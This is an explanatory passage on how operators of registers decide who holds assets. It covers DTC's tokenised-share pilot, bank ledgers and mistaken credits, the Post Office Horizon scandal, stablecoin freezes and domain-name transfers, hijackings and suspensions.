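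On 11 December 2025 DTC asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, for permission to run a pilot. The staff agreed the same day, and the SEC's *No-Action Letter Request Related to The Depository Trust Company's Development* (2025) contains both letters. A no-action letter means the staff will not recommend enforcement if the applicant does what it has described, but it does not settle any question of law. This one lapses three years after launch, and the staff can revoke it earlier.

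To take part, North registers a *wallet*, an address on a blockchain that DTC has approved. When North asks DTC to convert 10 shares, DTC moves them from North's account to a pooled account, and its software creates matching tokens in North's wallet. The shares cannot leave the pooled account until DTC destroys the tokens, so North can't sell them twice. North can send the tokens to any other registered wallet at any hour without instructing DTC. Cede remains the registered owner of the shares.

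A DTC program called LedgerScan monitors the blockchains and records which participant holds which tokens, and its record counts as DTC's official books. Article 8 defines the holder of an entitlement as the person identified in the intermediary's records, which suggests that LedgerScan's record decides who the holder is. But DTC also wrote that a participant remains the holder until it transfers the tokens, which suggests that the blockchain decides. The difference matters only if LedgerScan misses or misreads a transfer, in which case a court would have to choose between the two records. DTC expects LedgerScan to keep up with transfers almost in real time.

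DTC can also override the blockchains. It has a "root wallet" on each one, with keys that let it move, convert, create or destroy any of the tokens without the holder's key. It accepts only tokens that work this way and that can't go to an unregistered wallet. DTC is therefore not bound by a program's outcome, whereas the resale-royalty tokens that Bechtold and colleagues studied depend on a program enforcing its terms whatever a court thinks of them.

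In its request, DTC lists what it may use the root wallet to deal with:

- company events such as a dividend or an exchange of shares;
- erroneous entries;
- lost or stolen tokens;
- "malfeasance", which the request does not define.

DTC must report to SEC staff every quarter any use of the root wallet for these purposes, apart from company events. Neither letter requires a court order or the holder's consent for such use, or sets a deadline after which a transfer is safe. Agreements between DTC and its participants may fill some of these gaps. The SEC ordinarily publishes DTC's rule changes for comment and reviews them before they take effect, but the staff's letter lets the pilot skip that procedure. DTC must still tell the staff before it departs from its commitments.

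Such a power is useful because a thief who stole North's key could otherwise keep the tokens, and DTC points out that participants already have similar protection on its central ledger. But an ordinary delivery against payment becomes irreversible that evening, while DTC could, under the letter's terms, take back a token weeks later. Someone who lends against tokens would want to know when that risk ends.

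DTC has been more cautious about its own systems. Apart from reading the central ledger, the new software can only instruct it to move shares into or out of the pooled account and to pay cash from a company event. DTC also gives the tokens no value when it calculates how much a participant may owe, so a failure of the pilot should not spread to ordinary settlement.

On 15 July 2026, DTCC and more than 30 firms used tokens in real trades, including a share sale against payment and a securities loan. The full service opened on 28 October, and DTCC named 20 firms that had signed up, among them J.P. Morgan, Citi and Fidelity. It runs on two networks, Canton and a private one that DTCC operates, and more networks are due to follow in 2027.

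Participants can convert 34 securities so far. BTC-ECHO's *Tokenisierung vor dem Durchbruch* puts the total market value of these securities, whether or not they have been converted into tokens, at about $30 trillion. DTC converts shares only during business hours and aims to do so within 15 minutes. Demand is still uncertain. Morgan Stanley has converted some shares and Treasury securities. However, according to CryptoPotato's *Morgan Stanley Tokenizes US Stocks and Treasuries Through DTCC's New Service*, it has postponed trading in tokenised shares on its own platform from late 2026 to early 2027.

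In a case like Dole's, tokens could reduce the number of trades still waiting to settle, because a transfer takes effect within moments, but they wouldn't identify the investors. Even if North gives Anna the key to a wallet, DTC recognises only North as the holder, and the arrangement between North and Anna is private.

### What DTC decides and what it leaves to others

DTC decides which firms may join and which securities it will accept. It can refuse a delivery that breaks its limits, and it can stop participants from depositing or withdrawing a security, as it did with Dole's shares. Its rules set when a sale becomes final. A government can also require a depository to freeze assets it holds, as happened with Russian assets at Euroclear in Belgium.

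These decisions are hard to challenge. According to DTC, American courts have routinely rejected state-law claims against SEC-approved programs because federal law takes priority. It is less clear that this priority would protect the pilot, which rests on a letter from the SEC's staff rather than rules approved by the Commission.

DTC does not decide whether Anna agreed to a sale, whether North was allowed to lend her shares, or how North should divide a payment among its customers. It also does not examine the contracts between its participants. A participant that borrows money can pledge shares to the lender in DTC's accounts, and the lender can then move them into its own account without asking the borrower again. DTC does not check whether the borrower has missed a payment. If the lender had no right to take the shares, the borrower can sue the lender, but by then the shares may belong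 to a buyer who knew nothing of the dispute and can keep them.

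## Who decides whose money is in an account?

Unlike a broker, which holds shares on its customers' behalf, a bank owns the money its customers deposit. When a customer deposits $2,500, the bank owes the customer $2,500. The House of Lords established this rule for English law in 1848, in *Foley v Hill*, and American courts take the same view. *Deposit Account Financing*, an Australian law review article, quotes a judge's remark that a depositor has "money in the bank" only "in a popular sense". The remark comes from a 1967 case in which a man withdrew cash from an account he held jointly with the woman he lived with. Australia's High Court overturned his conviction for stealing from her, because the notes had belonged to the bank until the bank gave them to him.

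The balance on a bank statement is evidence of what the bank owes the customer, but the actual debt can be larger or smaller. In the 1970s an accounts clerk at Tai Hing, a Hong Kong textile company, forged about 300 cheques worth some HK$5.5 million. The company's banks deducted them from its accounts and sent monthly statements, which nobody at Tai Hing checked properly. In 1985 the Privy Council held that the banks still owed Tai Hing the money, because the company had never told them to pay it out and had no duty to check the statements. In the United States, a customer who doesn't report a forged cheque within a year of receiving the statement generally loses the claim, so the reduced balance can become the amount the bank owes.

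### One payment and three ledgers

Suppose Carla, who banks with East, sends $1,000 to David, who banks with West. Both banks have accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the payment goes through Fedwire, the Fed's system for large or urgent transfers.

1. Carla instructs East, which checks that the instruction comes from her and that she has enough money.
2. East reduces her balance by $1,000 and sends a payment order to the Federal Reserve.
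3. The Federal Reserve deducts $1,000 from East's account and adds it to West's. From this moment the payment between the banks is final.
4. West adds $1,000 to David's balance.

| Ledger | Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Owed to Carla | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Federal Reserve | Owed to East | $5,000,000 | $4,999,000 |
| Federal Reserve | Owed to West | $3,000,000 | $3,001,000 |
| West | Owed to David | $400 | $1,400 |

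Only these four numbers have changed. If East collapses a second after step 3, West keeps the $1,000. If the transfer fails before step 3, East has to refund Carla. West owes David the money as soon as the Federal Reserve has paid West, even if David's app still shows $400. David has a right to the money before West records it in his account, whereas the buyer of a German house has no title until the entry is made in the land register.

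If an impostor sent the instruction in Carla's name, the transfer between the banks at the Federal Reserve is still final, and the dispute is about whether East may charge it to her. For an American wire transfer, East may be able to charge her if it followed a reasonable security procedure that she had accepted. British law generally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

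### Credits that nobody owed

If the balance were the debt itself, a typing error could bankrupt a bank. Three recent errors were large enough to do so.

| | What staff meant to record | What they recorded | When somebody noticed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, April 2024 | $280 | $81 trillion | 90 minutes after posting | Reversed several hours later |
| Paxos, 15 October 2025 | A much smaller sum | $300 trillion in tokens | Immediately, according to Paxos | Destroyed within 30 minutes |
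| Bithumb, 6 February 2026 | 620,000 won in total | 620,000 bitcoins | About 20 minutes after the error | 618,212 recovered at once, and 125 still missing the next day |

When Citigroup mistakenly credited $81 trillion to a customer's account, an employee in payments and a second person checking the transaction both missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances, according to Quartz. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, which relies on reporting by the Financial Times, adds that no money left the bank and that Citigroup told its regulators about the "near miss". The bank had ten near misses in 2024. The amount was more than thirty times Citigroup's total assets. Legally, the bank did not owe the customer this sum, because the customer had paid in nothing that could have created such a debt, although Fortune (2025) wrote that the error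 "would have made one customer a trillionaire".

Paxos issues PYUSD, a digital token that PayPal sells and that is meant to be worth one dollar. Paxos mistakenly created $300 trillion of PYUSD during what it said was an internal transfer. The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025) puts the error at 3:12 p.m. in New York, and Bloomberg's *Paxos Mistakenly Issues $300 Trillion of PayPal Stablecoin* (2025) reports the same amount. Anyone could see the tokens on the public blockchain, but no customer received them.

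Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, had a harder problem because its customers had time to trade. An employee sending promotional rewards entered the amounts in "BTC" instead of Korean won. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb recovers most of 620,000 Bitcoins erroneously sent in promotion* (2026) says 249 users received an average of 2,490 bitcoins each, worth about $166 million. In a statement reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Crypto firm accidentally sends US$40bil in bitcoin to users* (2026), Bithumb said that 695 users were affected and that it blocked their accounts within 35 minutes. The larger number may include users who had qualified for the reward but not yet collected it.

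Like most exchanges, Bithumb keeps its customers' coins in its own wallets and records trades on an internal ledger. When it mistakenly recorded a payout of 620,000 bitcoins, no bitcoins moved on the blockchain. But the total on the ledger jumped from about 46,000 to about 665,000, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026). A rule against paying out more coins than the exchange holds would have blocked the entry, and Bithumb's rival Upbit has had one since 2017. The newspaper compares the error to one at Samsung Securities in 2018, when an employee paying a dividend entered shares instead of cash and staff sold some of the nonexistent shares.

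Before Bithumb stopped them, recipients sold 1,788 of the bitcoins to other customers, and the price on the exchange fell by 17%. Bithumb recouped 93% of what they had sold and covered the rest itself. It also promised to compensate customers who had sold in the panic, and by June it had paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*). *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* (채, 2026) reports that three Korean exchanges had been comparing their ledgers with their actual holdings only once a day, and that the regulator plans to require a comparison every five minutes.

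### Why the recipients couldn't keep the money

In most legal systems, someone who receives money by mistake has to return it, because otherwise they would gain at another's expense without a legal reason. The main defence is that the recipient believed the money was theirs and spent it in a way they otherwise wouldn't have. Someone who expected a reward of 2,000 won and received 2,490 bitcoins would struggle to show that they believed the bitcoins were theirs.

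While a mistaken credit is still in the account, the bank or exchange can reverse its own entry. Once the money has gone elsewhere, the bank or exchange needs the recipient's cooperation or has to go to court. Criminal law varies by country. In England, a person who knows that a credit is wrong and dishonestly does nothing about it commits an offence. In 2021, South Korea's Supreme Court acquitted a man of criminal breach of trust after he moved somebody else's misdirected bitcoins to his own accounts. He might have had a civil duty to return them, but that was not enough to make him guilty.

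A mistaken payment is riskier for the bank if the recipient was owed money. In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, roughly the whole outstanding loan. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that they had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

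In February 2021 a New York judge agreed with the lenders. An appeal court reversed this in September 2022, partly because the loan wasn't due until 2023 and the lenders should have asked why the money had arrived early. Citibank eventually won, but for two years it could do nothing about the entries because the transfers were final and it had no power over the lenders' accounts at other banks.

### Two ledgers that didn't match

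Staff at Citigroup and Bithumb could see what the correct balance was, but in 2024 thousands of Americans found that nobody could tell them their correct balances.

Synapse was a San Francisco company that connected financial apps to banks. One of these apps, Yotta, offered savings accounts with prize draws but had no banking licence. Its customers' money went into pooled accounts at Evolve Bank & Trust and other banks, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person. The banks knew the pooled totals but relied on Synapse for the individual balances. Synapse also moved customers' money between banks, so a shortage at one bank might have been matched by a surplus at another, or caused by an error in the ledger.

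Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. On 11 May it cut off Evolve's access to its systems. Evolve could no longer check who was entitled to what, so it froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people lost access to a total of about $265 million. In June the court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, reported that the banks held only about $180 million of it. She later put the shortfall at between $65 million and $96 million.

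She could give only a range because the ledgers did not agree with each other, and Synapse had no staff who could explain them and no money to pay accountants. Some banks paid their customers in full. Evolve did its own calculation with a consulting firm and concluded that other banks held most of the missing money. It offered $500 to one Yotta customer who had about $280,000 in her account.

Deposit insurance didn't help, because it pays when a bank fails and no bank had failed. Customers still had the same legal rights, but a right to a share of a pool is worth little if nobody can work out the share. In the Dole case, the judge could send the settlement money down the chain and leave each broker to pay its own customers, but in the Synapse case the firm in the middle of the chain was gone. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, settled a case against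 Synapse for a one-dollar penalty, which allowed the bureau to compensate the victims from its own fund.

### When a court believes the ledger

The British Post Office provides the best evidence that an operator can decide who owes what. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to cover losses they were responsible for. They regularly counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. If the cash fell short, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting.

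Some of the shortfalls existed only in Horizon. In 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. When the screen seemed to freeze, she pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded four transfers, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found 112 duplicated transfers, going back to 2010. The Post Office or the branch had corrected most of them. They could do this because a second branch should have received the cash, but other faults left no such trace for a subpostmaster to find.

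Fujitsu's engineers could also add or change transactions in a branch's accounts from their own offices. In the older version of Horizon, such an entry could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. The Post Office denied for years that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

The rules of evidence made these errors much harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a law reform body. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that courts therefore accepted a recorded shortfall as proof of an actual one unless the subpostmaster could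 show a fault in the computer.

The presumption is *rebuttable*, meaning that a defendant can overturn it. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant needs to show only that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. This was hard for subpostmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of Horizon's faults. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* says that the Post Office knew of faults that a subpostmaster could not have seen, and prosecuted without disclosing them. The Post Office had also argued for the repeal of section 69 in its response to the Law Commission.

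Civil cases went the same way. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, refused to pay shortfalls of about £25,000, which he blamed on Horizon. He couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 a judge found that the system was working properly and that he owed the money, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 made him bankrupt. In law, the balance was only evidence of what he owed, but it was enough to establish the debt because he had no evidence against it.

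### How the subpostmasters disproved it

Computer Weekly first reported the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009 (*Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, 2026). Led by Alan Bates, 555 subpostmasters later sued the Post Office, which spent more than £100 million of public money opposing them. Their experts got access to Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified about remote access. In December 2019, ten years after the magazine's first report, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so, and called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

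The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. The Post Office alone had obtained more than 700 convictions, and other prosecutors had brought further cases. After more than 100 successful appeals, the government decided that the courts would take too long, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the rest at once. Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, reports that the Act was meant to overturn about 900 convictions.

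So the operator did not make the final decision, but by then people had gone to prison or used their savings to pay the Post Office for money that had never been missing. Horizon is also unusual because the Post Office ran the register, claimed the debt and brought the prosecution. A bank customer in a dispute usually has a payslip, a receipt or another bank's record as evidence, and can complain to a regulator. Subpostmasters had little more than their own count of the cash, which the Post Office said they were lying about.

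### What should replace the presumption?

Law Gazette reports that nine experts, including the barrister Stephen Mason, warned the government in 2020 about the presumption. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it between January and April 2025. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) proposed that the prosecution should have to show that the software is reliable, with three levels of scrutiny.

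Reform is difficult because computer records now appear in a large share of prosecutions, including huge numbers of driving offences, and the old wording of section 69 could cover every text message. The ministry therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and leaving out what a device merely records, such as emails and photographs. This distinction seems sensible, although the ministry also proposed excluding breathalyser readings, which software calculates.

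Bringing back section 69, which required prosecutors to show that a computer worked, might not be enough, because the rule gives little protection if a court accepts the operator's assurance that it did. Investigators have found that Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon, was reasonably likely to have caused shortfalls. In 1998, when section 69 was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen, who had used Capture, of stealing £6,000. She died in 2003. In February 2026 her family were still waiting for the result of her appeal, and nobody convicted over Capture had been cleared.

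In early 2026 a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to change the presumption. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes the minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". The presumption was still law at that point, more than six years after Fraser's judgment.

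### Tokens that the issuer can freeze

A *stablecoin*, such as PYUSD, is a token on a blockchain that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Falk's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, whose title misstates the amount minted, explains that Paxos, the issuer, creates tokens when a customer deposits dollars and destroys them when a customer withdraws dollars. A holder can send tokens to somebody else without asking Paxos, so they work a little like cash.

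The issuer of a stablecoin keeps control through the program that runs the token. It can put an address on a list, and the program then refuses any transfer from that address. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze tokens but cannot destroy them in somebody else's wallet. Paxos can wipe the balance of a frozen address. Tether, the largest issuer, can do the same, and it often issues new tokens to the victim of a theft or to the police. These powers are close to DTC's power over tokenised shares, except that stablecoins circulate among the general public.

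Destroying a stablecoin also means the issuer no longer has to redeem it. The issuer keeps the dollars that backed the coin, so it gains what the holder loses unless it creates a replacement for someone.

Issuers have not always agreed on when to freeze tokens. In August 2022 the American government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where tokens came from. Circle froze about $75,000 of its token, USDC, held at the listed addresses. Tether did not freeze its own tokens there, and said that no American authority had asked it to. In November 2024 an appeal court ruled that the government had exceeded its powers in sanctioning the service's programs, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. By then, holders of the frozen USDC had been unable to use it for more than two years.

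The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires licensed American stablecoin issuers to be technically able to seize, freeze, destroy or block the transfer of their tokens, and to do so when they receive a lawful order. The order must come from a court or a federal agency with authority to issue it, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers whose tokens trade on American platforms must also be able to comply. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

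The Act also protects holders against the issuer. Every token must have at least a dollar of reserves behind it, in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets. The issuer must publish what the reserves contain each month, have an accounting firm examine the figures, and explain how holders can redeem their tokens. If the issuer becomes insolvent, holders can claim the reserves before other creditors.

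These conditions apply to government orders. The Act contains much less about issuers that freeze an address on their own initiative, under terms of service that most holders have never read. A holder whose tokens are frozen this way can sue, but the tokens stay frozen in the meantime. A bank customer who disputes a frozen account is in a similar position, except that the bank knows who they are. Many stablecoin holders bought their tokens from someone other than the issuer and have never had an account with it, so they may first have to prove that the wallet is theirs.

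## Who decides who holds a domain name?

A domain name, such as wikipedia.org, is a label that several databases connect to a computer on the internet. Unlike a stablecoin, whose backing dollars still exist when the issuer freezes it, a domain name has no separate asset behind it. A holder who loses the database entry loses the use of the name, even if a court would later rule in the holder's favour.

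Suppose Eva sells cakes through evascakes.com. She got the name from Oak, a *registrar*, or company that sells domain names to the public. Oak placed it with Verisign, the American company that acts as the *registry* for .com and keeps the single list of names with that ending. The registries sit below the *root zone*, a file that lists every ending, from .com to Iran's .ir. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, approves the operator of each ending.

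| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Root zone | Verisign, which edits the file after ICANN approves a change | The location of the .com servers |
| .com registry | Verisign | For evascakes.com: Oak as registrar, Eva's name servers, any locks, the expiry date |
| Customer database | Oak | For evascakes.com: Eva's name, email address and payments |
| Name servers | Eva's web host | The numerical address of the computer with her website |

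Verisign's entry for a .com name doesn't identify the holder. Only Oak's record does, much as only a broker's books show which customer owns a share. An impostor can therefore take the name by deceiving Oak, without dealing with Verisign.

Henderson (2016), in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, explained for an American appeal court how a browser finds a website. For Eva's customers it works like this:

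1. The browser asks a caching server, which the customer's internet provider usually runs. If that server has looked up evascakes.com recently, it answers from memory.
2. Otherwise it asks a root server for the location of the .com servers.
3. It asks a .com server for the location of Eva's name servers.
4. It asks those name servers for the numerical address, and the browser connects.

Nobody in this sequence checks whether Eva agreed to the entry. If Verisign's record changes to list an impostor's name servers, her visitors and email go to the impostor. The change spreads gradually because caches can keep the old answer for up to two days.

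### Moving a name

If Eva sells the name to Frank, who also uses Oak, Oak can change its customer record without telling Verisign. If Frank uses another registrar, Pine, Verisign has to change its entry too. The companies' computers handle this through the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP), a standard set of commands that registrars use to ask a registry to create, transfer, update or delete a name.

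1. Eva gets an authorisation code from Oak. It works as a password for that one name, and she gives it to Frank.
2. Frank gives the code to Pine, which sends Verisign a transfer command containing it.
3. Verisign's system rejects the command if the code is wrong or the name has a lock. Otherwise it marks the transfer as pending and notifies Oak.
4. Oak can approve the transfer, or reject it on limited grounds such as evidence of fraud. If Oak does nothing for five days, Verisign's system completes the transfer.

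A thief who has the code therefore only needs the theft to go unnoticed for a few days. In January 2005, somebody using stolen credit card details got a British reseller to request a transfer of panix.com, which belonged to a New York internet provider. Koonce (2005), in *Guarding Against Domain Name Hijacking*, reports that Panix recovered the name two days later, after its customers had lost many emails.

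Locks are status codes in the registry's entry for a name. The registrar sets the codes that start with "client". If Oak sets clientTransferProhibited, Verisign must reject any transfer. If Oak sets clientHold, Verisign stops publishing the name, so the website and email fail. But Oak can remove its own codes, so a thief who deceives Oak can get them removed. The registry sets the codes that start with "server", and a registrar's commands can't remove them. CentralNic Reseller's *EPP Status Codes* mentions that Verisign offers such locks as a service.

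The registry's hold, serverHold, has the same effect as clientHold. Nominet, which runs the .uk registry, defines it in *Locks* as a ban on publishing the name's delegation, the record that leads browsers to its name servers. Eva would still be the holder and could usually renew the name, but the name wouldn't work.

### The theft of perl.com

On 27 January 2021, volunteers who look after websites for the programming language Perl noticed that perl.com no longer led to their site. Tom Christiansen, a well-known Perl author, had held the name since the 1990s. *The Hijacking of Perl.com* (2021), by the site's editor, brian d foy, describes what probably happened, based partly on what other victims had told him.

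In September 2020 somebody deceived Christiansen's registrar, Network Solutions, probably with forged documents. An ICANN rule barred transfers for 60 days after a change to the holder's contact details, so the thieves waited until December to move the name to a registrar called BizCN. They did not change the name servers, so the website kept working and nobody noticed. In January they moved the name again, to Key-Systems in Germany, and offered it for sale at $190,000.

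According to the volunteers' log, *perl.com hijacked* (2021), Verisign had restored the correct name servers for perl.com by 2 February. Network Solutions had recovered the name by 5 February. Neither account mentions a court order. The recovery took nine days, whereas the Reverend Hall was still without his house in Luton three months after he discovered the fraud.

Operators who can reverse an entry themselves can act quickly, but they also choose whom to help. foy thinks Perl was lucky because people at the companies knew the language and knew that the name was Christiansen's. Other victims of the same thieves got little help, and foy doubts that the holder of an obscure name would have done as well.

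### Property or a service

If an honest buyer had paid the $190,000, the companies would have faced a harder question. The answer depends partly on whether a domain name is property or only a service that a registrar provides.

In 1997 the sportswear company Umbro won a case against a Canadian company that had registered umbro.com. The Canadian company owed $23,489.98 in legal costs, so Umbro asked a Virginia court to make Network Solutions give up 38 of the debtor's domain names for auction. This procedure, *garnishment*, lets a creditor collect what a third party owes the debtor.

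Kinser (2000), writing for the majority of Virginia's Supreme Court in *Network Solutions, Inc. v. Umbro International, Inc.*, rejected a creditor's claim to a debtor's domain names. She wrote that a holder has a contractual right to use a name for a fixed period, but that this right can't exist apart from the registrar's service. She reasoned that if creditors could seize it, they could also seize a debtor's prepaid satellite television channel. Two judges dissented, arguing that the debtor had paid, Network Solutions had completed the registration, and the exclusive use of the names was already a valuable asset.

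Network Solutions had conceded in court that the right to use a domain name is a form of property, but the majority thought it didn't need to decide that. The question matters because the contract let Network Solutions revoke or transfer any name at its sole discretion on 30 days' notice, and a holder with only a contract has no rights beyond what those terms leave.

Gary Kremen registered sex.com in 1994, when domain names were free. Stephen Cohen, who had been in prison for impersonating a bankruptcy lawyer, then sent the registrar, Network Solutions, a forged letter in which Kremen's company, Online Classifieds, supposedly gave up the name. According to the letter, Cohen was passing it on because the company had no internet connection. Network Solutions transferred the name without contacting Kremen, and later told him it was too late to undo the transfer.

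A court eventually ordered the name returned and awarded Kremen $65 million, but Cohen moved his money offshore and disappeared, so Kremen pursued Network Solutions. In *Kremen v. Network Solutions, Inc*, Kozinski (2003) held for a federal appeal court that Kremen had no contract, because he had paid nothing, but that he did have property. The court found that a domain name is property because it is a precisely defined interest, one person can control it exclusively, and the holder has a legitimate claim to do so. Network Solutions could therefore be liable for *conversion*, which means wrongfully disposing of someone else's property, even if it had not been careless. Kozinski compared Network Solutions to a company that gives away a shareholder's shares because of a forged letter.

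The Canadian company held its domain names under a contract, and its creditor could not seize them. Kremen had no contract, but the court treated his domain name as property. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerned a Virginia debt-collection statute and the other an operator's liability under California law. Courts in the two states have still reached different conclusions. Techdirt's *Virginia Court Says Domain Names Are Not Property* (2014) describes a later bankruptcy dispute in which a court relied on *Umbro* to treat a web address as a service. *Kremen* is more useful to most holders, since it gives the registrar a reason to check transfer requests. But registrars now charge fees, and their standard terms usually limit what a customer can claim.

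The court that decided *Kremen* considered the rights of honest buyers in *CRS Recovery v. Laxton* in 2010. Under California law, a thief can't pass on good title to a domain name, even to an honest buyer, but someone who tricked the holder into handing it over can. Christiansen hadn't agreed to transfer perl.com, so under that law a buyer would probably have had to return it.

Whether a whole ending such as .ir can be property is still open. Victims of terrorist attacks, holding large judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea, asked for control of those countries' endings so that they could sell or license them. Henderson assumed, without deciding, that the endings were property, and refused because of the harm to others. ICANN could have had the root zone changed to send queries for .ir to the victims' servers, but the list of .ir names was on servers in Iran, and the victims couldn't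 have directed anyone to the websites on it. (At that time the US Commerce Department also had to authorise such changes. That role ended in October 2016.)

### Taking a name from its holder

Trademark owners can challenge a domain name under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), which is cheaper than a lawsuit. ICANN requires registrars of .com and other generic endings to include the policy in their contracts with holders. The complainant must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. One or three panellists decide, normally on written submissions, and can only order the name cancelled or transferred to the complainant. The registrar carries out the decision after ten business days unless the holder goes to court first.

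The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, is the busiest provider of these panels. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports 6,282 cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, including cases under similar policies for country endings. Disputes overall may not have increased, since GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* counts UDRP decisions by all five providers and finds a very slight fall. More than 8% of cases end without a decision, usually because the parties settle. These numbers are small beside the more than 150 million names in .com.

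A 1999 statute also lets American trademark owners sue the domain name itself when they can't reach its holder, and the court can order the name cancelled or transferred. Because Verisign is in Virginia, a federal court there can hear a case about a .com name whose holder and registrar are both abroad.

Prosecutors use the same connection. In February 2012 they obtained a warrant for bodog.com, a gambling site that used a Canadian registrar, and served it on Verisign, which changed the entry without needing the registrar's cooperation. Such a seizure can take effect before any trial. American officials seized dajaz1.com, a music blog, in November 2010 over alleged copyright infringement and returned it in December 2011 without having brought a case against it.

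### Suspension without a court

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registries and registrars of generic endings to act when they have good evidence that somebody is using a name for abuse. ICANN's *New Report* (2024) defines abuse as malware, networks of hijacked computers, phishing, diverting visitors to fake sites, and spam that delivers any of these. The definition does not cover objectionable website content.

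In the first two years of DNS abuse enforcement, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 domain names, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) shows that new abuse complaints then jumped to 4,420 in April 2026, from a monthly average of 1,030 over the previous year. That month ICANN also presented a plan to look for operators who ignore abuse even when no one has complained.

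Some registries suspend names before there is any abuse. Radix, which runs .online, .site and .tech, suspends names it finds suspicious based on trademarks in the name, registration patterns and name servers, according to Openprovider's *Abuse investigation by registries*. Other registries rely on outside blacklists. A help page from NiceNIC says that holders of suspended .top names have to check whether Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, has listed the name.

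A developer called Tony S. lost the use of a .online name when Radix suspended it because Google's Safe Browsing service listed the site as dangerous. Radix wanted Google to clear the site before it lifted the hold. Google would review the listing only if he proved that he controlled the name, which required the name to work. A poster in *Registries blocking domains on Google's Safe Browsing blacklist*, a discussion among domain traders, called this a circular dependency. Feedbagel's *The Risks of Using .online Domains* quotes Tony S. as saying that Google removed the listing within 40 minutes of his complaint appearing on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He then had to ask Radix to lift the hold.

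This is only one case, and it doesn't show how often registries suspend names without a person looking at them, a figure they don't generally publish. Interisle Consulting Group's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) found that registrars and registries had suspended only small percentages of blacklisted names, while criminal gangs registered hundreds of thousands of names. The report argues that sales incentives lead operators to tolerate abuse. Automatic checks can therefore suspend an honest holder's name without doing much to stop the gangs, because a gang can register another name more easily than a business can change its address.

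The 2024 terms require operators to act against abuse but create no appeal procedure for a holder whose name is suspended by mistake. The holder keeps the registration, just as the owner of a frozen bank account keeps a claim to the money, but has to persuade the operator to lift the suspension.

### What limits the operator

The domain name register comes closer to letting its operator decide who holds title than the registers of land, securities or money do. A registrar or registry can move or disable a name by changing its own database, and the rest of the internet follows automatically. Holders have no possession to fall back on, as a homeowner does, and no public fund like HM Land Registry's to compensate them. But an operator can be sued, as Network Solutions was, and ICANN can replace it.

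Replacing a registry depends on *data escrow*. A registry sends an independent company a full copy of its data every week and the changes on the other days, and the company releases the data to ICANN if the registry fails. ICANN also keeps emergency back-end operators under contract. If a registry's essential services, such as answering lookups, stay down beyond set limits, one of these operators can load the data and run the ending until ICANN finds a permanent operator. ICANN first used this arrangement in December 2017, when Nominet took over .wed, a tiny ending for weddings and a far smaller job than moving .com would be.

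Verisign's data wouldn't identify the holders of .com names, so registrars have to deposit their customer records as well. Not all do so reliably, and ICANN (2026) received 47 complaints about their deposits in April 2026. Escrow protects holders only against an operator's failure, because if somebody has already changed Eva's entry to Frank, the next deposited copy will name Frank.

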